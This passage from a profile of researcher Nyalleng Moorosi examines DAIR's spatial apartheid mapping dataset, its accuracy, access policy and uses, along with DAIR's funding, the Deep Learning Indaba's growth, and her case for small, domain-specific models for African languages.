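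The precision results deserve more caution. The paper reports that precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, was about 90 per cent or more for most classes. For wealthy areas, it rises from 0.895 to 0.997 as the required overlap between predicted and labelled areas goes from 50 to 99 per cent, although a stricter requirement should lower it. The calculation may have left out the areas that missed the threshold. A poster for the project by Mfupe, Klein and colleagues, with the same title as the paper, gives a plainer measure, the average overlap between predicted and labelled areas as a share of their combined area. This was 66 per cent with four classes and 46 per cent with 12. The best system on a comparable ten-class task had reached 55 per cent.

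All these tests compare the model with the team's own labels, so if the students mistook a township for a suburb and the model repeated the mistake, it would count as correct. Sefala noticed that the algorithms were getting certain townships wrong, including the one where she grew up, and corrected them from her own experience, according to TimesLIVE's *African software developers using artificial intelligence to fight inequality* (2022). One person can do this for only a few places. DAIR's *spatial apartheid mapping*, a public map of the dataset, lets anyone report a neighbourhood that seems to have the wrong label.

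Using four classes also lost some of the detail the project set out to provide. The non-wealthy class combines townships with informal settlements, villages and collective living quarters. The wealthy class combines suburbs with smallholdings and farms, partly on the basis of property prices, although many people who live on South African farms are labourers. Sefala had objected that the government merged townships with suburbs. The four-class version separates them, but it can't show which non-wealthy areas are townships.

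MIT Technology Review reported that the team had found over 70 per cent of South African land to be vacant and much less land allocated to townships than to suburbs. The paper classes 97.61 per cent of pixels as background, meaning that no building stands nearby. Crops, mountains and nature reserves all count, so neither percentage is an estimate of land available for housing. The paper counts townships separately from suburbs only in the 19 trial images, where townships cover two and a half times as many pixels as suburbs. The article's claim may well hold per resident, since townships are much more crowded, but neither source gives figures for land per resident.

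### Gauteng from 2011 to 2017

The dataset's main purpose was to show how neighbourhoods change. As a demonstration, the researchers took a model trained on Gauteng's 2011 labels, ran it on 2017 images and compared its output with the 2011 labels. They estimated that about 90 per cent of vacant land had stayed vacant. Of the vacant land that developers had built on, about 60 per cent had become wealthy residential areas and 30 per cent non-wealthy ones.

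They also estimated that only about 45 per cent of wealthy pixels were still wealthy. It is hard to believe that more than half of Gauteng's wealthy land stopped being wealthy in six years. More likely, the method counts the model's mistakes as change, because it compares predictions for one year with labels for another. The team had also shrunk the sharper 2017 images to match the older ones. Running the model on both years and comparing the predictions would have removed some of this error.

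The researchers called the results preliminary and said they could not measure their accuracy because nobody had labelled the 2017 images. The finding about new building is more believable than the one about wealthy land because it agrees with a separate study of Gauteng, which found that wealthy formal housing dominated construction. That study also found that shopping malls, which are often surrounded by wealthy neighbourhoods, spread by 106 per cent between 2001 and 2016.

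### Who can use the data

The paper warned that insurers might use a map of poor neighbourhoods to charge marginalised communities more, lenders might use it to decide on loans, and police or armed forces might combine it with other data for surveillance or targeting. Sefala told Mozilla that this was why the team tried "to be gate keepers". At first they gave the data only to people who applied through a form and explained what they wanted it for.

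Access to the dataset widened in stages. In June 2023 the team deposited a version as *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge Data* (Sefala, Gebru and colleagues, 2023), with Moorosi listed as one of four creators. An online contest, CodaLab's *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Machine Learning Challenge* (2023), ran that July and August. DAIR planned a free release on its website for 2 February 2024, and the Harvard Dataverse, a public research archive, has a record for *The Legacy of Spatial Apartheid Dataset* (Sefala, 2024) dated 14 February.

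DAIR kept some of the old restrictions when it released the data. As of late 2025, academics and others could get the data free for non-commercial use, but they still had to request it through a form. The form may keep a bank from getting the files to score thousands of addresses at once, if the bank is honest about its purpose. It does little to stop a loan officer from looking up one applicant's neighbourhood on DAIR's public map.

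The best-documented user of the data is the Human Sciences Research Council (HSRC), a South African policy research body. DAIR shared the data with the HSRC in January 2024, and MIT Technology Review reported that the council was using it to advise the government on budgets for HIV treatment programmes. Sefala said officials could not allocate resources realistically without knowing where the townships were and how fast their populations were growing.

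HIV prevalence varies greatly from place to place. *HIV-Prevalence in South Africa by settlement type* cites research in one rural part of KwaZulu-Natal where prevalence ranged from 6 to 39 per cent. A map with one class for all non-wealthy areas would not show such large differences within a single district, so the HSRC would need to combine the map with health records. There is no record of whether the advice changed any budget.

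Sefala also hoped to support Ndifuna Ukwazi, a Cape Town nonprofit that campaigns for fairer use of urban land. In September 2023, the nonprofit had launched a map of 2,700 parcels of vacant or underused public land in the city to rebut the government's argument that there was nowhere to build affordable homes. That map suits this purpose better than satellite images, which cannot show who owns the land. Nick Budlender, a researcher at Ndifuna Ukwazi, thought Sefala's data could add evidence of how townships were changing.

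The dispute over land in Cape Town later reached the Constitutional Court, which ruled in mid-2026 that the city and the Western Cape government must provide affordable housing in well-located areas (Africa Is Country, *Who will pay to belong to South Africa?*, 2026). Bloom (2026), in *The truth of spatial apartheid*, described the ruling as confirming that the city's government perpetuates spatial apartheid. There is no sign that the dataset played a part in the case, and there is no documented use or extension of it from 2025 or 2026. Its labels describe 2011, so officials who want to know where Cape Town's townships have grown since then would have to rely on a model's predictions or make new labels.

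## Her role at DAIR, the Deep Learning Indaba and her views on AI in Africa

DAIR, which released the satellite dataset, is a small research nonprofit funded by grants from charitable foundations. Timnit Gebru launched it on 2 December 2021, a year after her exit from Google. In the launch statement, DAIR's *Timnit Gebru Launches Independent AI Research Institute* (2021), she complained that people had come to see AI as inevitable and beyond human control. She wanted researchers in different countries to choose their own questions and study them in their own communities, without a large technology company setting the agenda. She told The Washington Post, in remarks that Face2Face Africa republished, that she had long been frustrated because none of the existing incentive structures suited the work she wanted to do.

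### People and money at DAIR

DAIR describes its team as researchers, organisers and activists across North America, Europe and Africa. A DAIR staff page, whose biographies seem to date from 2023, listed the sociologist Alex Hanna as director of research. Its fellows included Adrienne Williams, a labour organiser who had delivered parcels for Amazon, and Meron Estefanos, a radio journalist who negotiates the release of kidnapped refugees. Another fellow, Krystal Kauffman, organised workers on Mechanical Turk, the site where Moorosi's Google colleagues had tested their measures of diversity and inclusion.

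DAIR hires refugees and gig workers as researchers, which few computer science departments would do. It does so because it considers them the people AI systems harm most, according to *Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute*, its entry in Idealist's directory of nonprofits. The MacArthur Foundation's *The Distributed Artificial Intelligence Research Institute* lists three areas of DAIR's work: gathering data that marginalised groups can use to argue for change, developing ways of doing research without exploiting the people it studies, and imagining alternative technologies. The apartheid mapping project fits the first area.

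DAIR started with $3.7 million from the MacArthur, Ford, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Its organisational home was another nonprofit, Code for Science and Society (CS&S), which announced the arrangement in *The Distributed AI Research Institute joins CS&S*. The Rockefeller Foundation made its grant to CS&S for DAIR's use. Such arrangements let a new project accept charitable money before it becomes a charity itself. By 2025, MacArthur and Ford were listing DAIR as the recipient of their grants.

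MacArthur's 2025 grant was $800,000 over 22 months, and Ford Foundation's *General Support* records $1.25 million for January 2025 to September 2026. Together they come to about $1.15 million a year, which is not much for an institute with people on three continents, though DAIR may have other donors. Both grants are for general support, so DAIR can decide how to spend them, which gives it more independence than a larger sum tied to a donor's chosen project would. But the Ford grant has now ended, and it is unclear whether the foundation has renewed it. Moorosi had complained of shifting budgets in her public-sector work, and an institute that depends on two-year grants faces the same problem.

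### Moorosi's post

Moorosi probably joined the institute in 2022 or 2023. She was not part of it at its launch, or at least not publicly; The Hindu reported at the time that Raesetje Sefala was its first research fellow. Moorosi's paper on medical datasets still listed her affiliation as Google in February 2022, although researchers sometimes publish under an old affiliation after moving. She appears on the institute's staff page from about 2023.

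DAIR still lists Moorosi, with "Research Fellow" beneath her name and "senior researcher" in the text of her profile. The two titles may not mean different things, since the page uses both for the same job. Other organisations mostly call her a fellow.

Her documented work at DAIR consists mainly of the mapping project, on which she advised Sefala, and her essay on who should profit from technology built on Indigenous languages. When she attended a meeting in Mauritius in November 2024, DS-I Africa described her work as focused on how to build "with and within community". The mapping project, which had student labellers from every province, is one example. No dated account of her current research seems to be public.

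Outside DAIR, Moorosi is a member of the A+ Alliance, an international coalition that works to detect and correct gender bias in AI. She joined before she left Google, since CERN's *Moorosi, Nyalleng*, a biography from her Google years, mentions her membership. The CDAC Network, a group of humanitarian and media organisations that tries to improve communication with people in disasters and conflicts, also profiles her on its website. Her role in the network and her duties in the alliance are undocumented.

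### The Deep Learning Indaba

Moorosi was involved with the Deep Learning Indaba before she worked at Google or DAIR. "Indaba" is an isiZulu word for an important community meeting, and deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. Vukosi Marivate, her former CSIR colleague and another of its founders, writes in *The Deep Learning Indaba is, and always will be, its people* (2026), an essay on his website, that the organisers want Africans to shape AI research and technology as well as use what others have made.

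African researchers had a practical reason to want their own meeting, because many of the field's largest conferences take place in the United States and Canada, and visa problems have often kept Africans away. AI moves so quickly that a researcher who keeps missing these conferences can fall behind, according to MIT Technology Review's *The future of AI research is in Africa*. Meeting in Africa removes the need for an American visa, but travel within the continent can be slow. One researcher spent nearly 24 hours on a trip to Morocco that would have taken seven or eight on a direct flight.

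About 300 people came to the first Indaba, at the University of the Witwatersrand in 2017. Marivate helped organise it and stayed on the board until December 2025. DAIR calls Moorosi a founding member of the Indaba and the CDAC Network calls her a co-founder, but neither describes what she did to set it up.

By August 2025, when the Indaba met at the University of Rwanda in Kigali, it had more than tripled in size. Deep Learning Indaba's *Urunana Impact Report* (2025) lists 2,974 applicants and 988 people who attended in person. The figure of about 1,300 in press reports was the number accepted. If these figures are right, the organisers turned away more than half of the applicants, and about a quarter of those accepted did not come. Some of them may have joined the 200 or more people who took part online. Others may have been unable to afford the journey, since the organisers gave only 390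 travel grants.

The report also describes most attendees as students, but its counts of undergraduate, master's and doctoral students add up to 358, or 36 per cent of attendees. It gives the share of women as 40 per cent in one place and 44 per cent in another. Even 40 per cent is four times the share of women among Google's AI research staff that The Standard cited in 2019, although it is easier to balance the gender mix at a conference with many students than among a company's staff.

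Local organisers run smaller meetings, called IndabaX, for people who cannot get to the main one. The Indaba chose organisers in 47 countries in 2025. Three of the planned meetings fell through for lack of money or organisation, and about 6,000 people attended the other 44. The Indaba's grants averaged $2,000 per event, or roughly $15 a head, so local teams must find rooms, speakers and much of the money themselves. These meetings probably reach more beginners than a larger meeting in one city could.

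The Deep Learning Indaba admits that before 2025 it had not systematically gathered evidence on whether it changes people's careers. Participants it surveyed gave the meeting 4.5 out of 5 for helping to shape their ideas about study or work, but people who enjoyed the week were presumably more likely to respond. The research groups that grew out of the Indaba are better evidence. Masakhane, which works on African languages, began as a workshop there, as did groups on computer vision, climate and health. The 2025 meeting also produced the Indaba's first full set of peer-reviewed proceedings, with 19 papers.

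The next meeting was at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos, Nigeria, in the first week of August 2026. According to Marivate, participants discussed AI safety, the governance of AI and whether African countries should control their own computing power. Margaret Mitchell, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team when Moorosi was publishing with it, was a keynote speaker. The Indaba will return to South Africa in 2027 for its tenth anniversary, and from 2028 countries will bid to host it.

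### African products for African industries

In October 2025 Abdullahi Tsanni reported in MIT Technology Review that Moorosi wants African industries to adopt products that Africans have built, and more local ventures to grow alongside the jobs that foreign firms offer. She also wants AI strategies to reflect African priorities, such as labour protections and mineral rights.

A researcher who trains at the Indaba and then joins a foreign company's laboratory, as Moorosi did in Accra, gains a salary and experience, but the company decides what to build. A local firm can make different choices if somebody buys its products, which is why adoption by industry matters so much to her argument. A bank or clinic that pays for a local system helps keep the firm in business, and its staff will soon find out where the system fails.

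Labour and minerals belong in an AI strategy because the industry already depends on both. Companies hire African workers to label training data and moderate social media, and the Democratic Republic of Congo mines most of the world's cobalt, a metal used in batteries. A strategy that covered only startups and skills would leave out many of the Africans the industry affects most. Moorosi does not appear to have said publicly which laws she would change.

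Money is the most obvious obstacle. Investors often ignore startups that work on African languages because the markets are small, political support is lacking and internet infrastructure is poor, according to Asmelash Teka Hadgu, whose remarks the Lifeboat Foundation reposted. Hadgu, a part-time fellow at DAIR, co-founded Lesan, which makes translation software for Amharic and Tigrinya.

The Indaba has faced the same shortage. Its Ideathon competition gives small sums to promising projects, and in 2025 most of the 54 applications were for practical products rather than research. Only two of the products won funding, a phone app for spotting counterfeit medicines and a maternal health service. The organisers said that more and more entrants were startups that needed more than the competition was designed to provide. Mentors and small grants can help someone build a prototype, but selling to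 hospitals takes far more capital.

Computing power is also scarce. The African Union warned in 2024 that the continent was meeting only 10 per cent of its demand for data centres, as Sam Peters reported for CNN in *Africa has thousands of languages*. An African firm can rent computers abroad, but it pays a foreign supplier for one of its main inputs. Moorosi has no documented plan for raising the capital or building the data centres, and she has said more about the shortage of data.

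### Small models and costly mistakes

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from large amounts of text, and most African languages have very little. Tigrinya has around 9 million speakers, but its Wikipedia has 335 articles, compared with more than 7 million in English. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages* (Hussen and colleagues, 2025) compared 20 models and found that together they supported 42 of Africa's roughly 2,000 languages. Only Amharic, Swahili, Afrikaans and Malagasy had consistent support.

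That leaves out about 98 per cent of the languages but a much smaller share of the people, because some of the supported languages have tens of millions of speakers and many Africans speak several languages. Chinasa T. Okolo, who founded the research institute Technēculturǎ, told Peters that Finland is a better market for companies like Apple and Google, even though Swahili has more speakers than Finnish.

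Moorosi proposes building small models for particular jobs. She told Peters that a general model trained on little data will make many mistakes, but a small, focused dataset can produce an accurate model if it is limited to one subject. She describes choosing that subject as "prioritizing error". She can tolerate mistakes from a system that tells people what is happening in downtown Nairobi, but mistakes about banking or health care could do serious harm.

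A system that gets one answer in twenty wrong may only waste someone's evening if it answers questions about concerts, but it may kill a child if it answers questions about doses of medicine. Average accuracy doesn't show this difference, much as it didn't show the pruned networks' mistakes on rare groups in her work at Google. Developers with a fixed budget should therefore spend more of it on data and testing for the medical system, even if more people would use the concert system.

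African Next Voices, a project unconnected with Moorosi, shows what this might look like. Over two years its teams recorded 9,000 hours of speech in 18 languages from South Africa, Kenya and Nigeria. Marivate, who led the South African team, said it concentrated on important subjects such as health and agriculture. Written material in isiNdebele was so scarce that the team used a government manual for goat herders to help write its prompts.

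The weakness of a specialised model is that people will not always stay within its subject. A farmer who gets good advice about maize may well ask the same system about a fever, and the system has to detect that it cannot answer. The subjects where Moorosi worries most about errors are also among those where small datasets are most useful, so a developer still has to show that the finished model is safe enough for a clinic. Narrowing the subject makes that testing easier, which is a good argument for her approach.

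In 2026 Anri Lombard, Jan Buys, Francois Meyer and their team at the University of Cape Town released MzansiLM, a language model, along with its training data, which include all 11 of South Africa's official written languages. The model is tiny compared with big companies' models, according to African Business' *Not lost in translation* (2026), but it is the kind of African-built technology that Moorosi wants local industries to adopt.

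She also thinks that data alone will not be enough, because the people who build a model must know a culture well enough to judge how serious the model's errors are. Her example is the St George's cross, which has associations with right-wing politics in Britain that someone from Ghana or Lesotho might not notice. Outsiders also miss meanings in African countries, with worse consequences. A DAIR study found that social media companies had failed to remove hate speech about ethnic violence in Ethiopia partly because neither their software nor their moderators recognised the slang.

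Moorosi told Peters that without such knowledge, nobody can make AI systems whose judgments are "aligned to our beliefs and values". She was talking about culture, and she does not appear to have made any public statement about AI hype, extreme risks from AI or AI safety as a field.

Her most ambitious aim is for AI to work in every language, "even for languages that have one speaker". She believes that all languages deserve "representation or preservation", and the two require different work. Recordings, a dictionary and a grammar can preserve a language with one speaker, but a useful chatbot in that language would need far more examples than one person could provide and would have almost no users.

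For larger languages the aim is more realistic, but collecting text is only part of the job. Most African languages lack the dictionaries and grammars that would standardize how they are written. Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has three common spellings of the country's name: uRwanda, Urwanda and u Rwanda. A program that treats these as different words will learn less from each, so people have to agree on one spelling or teach the program that all three mean the same place.
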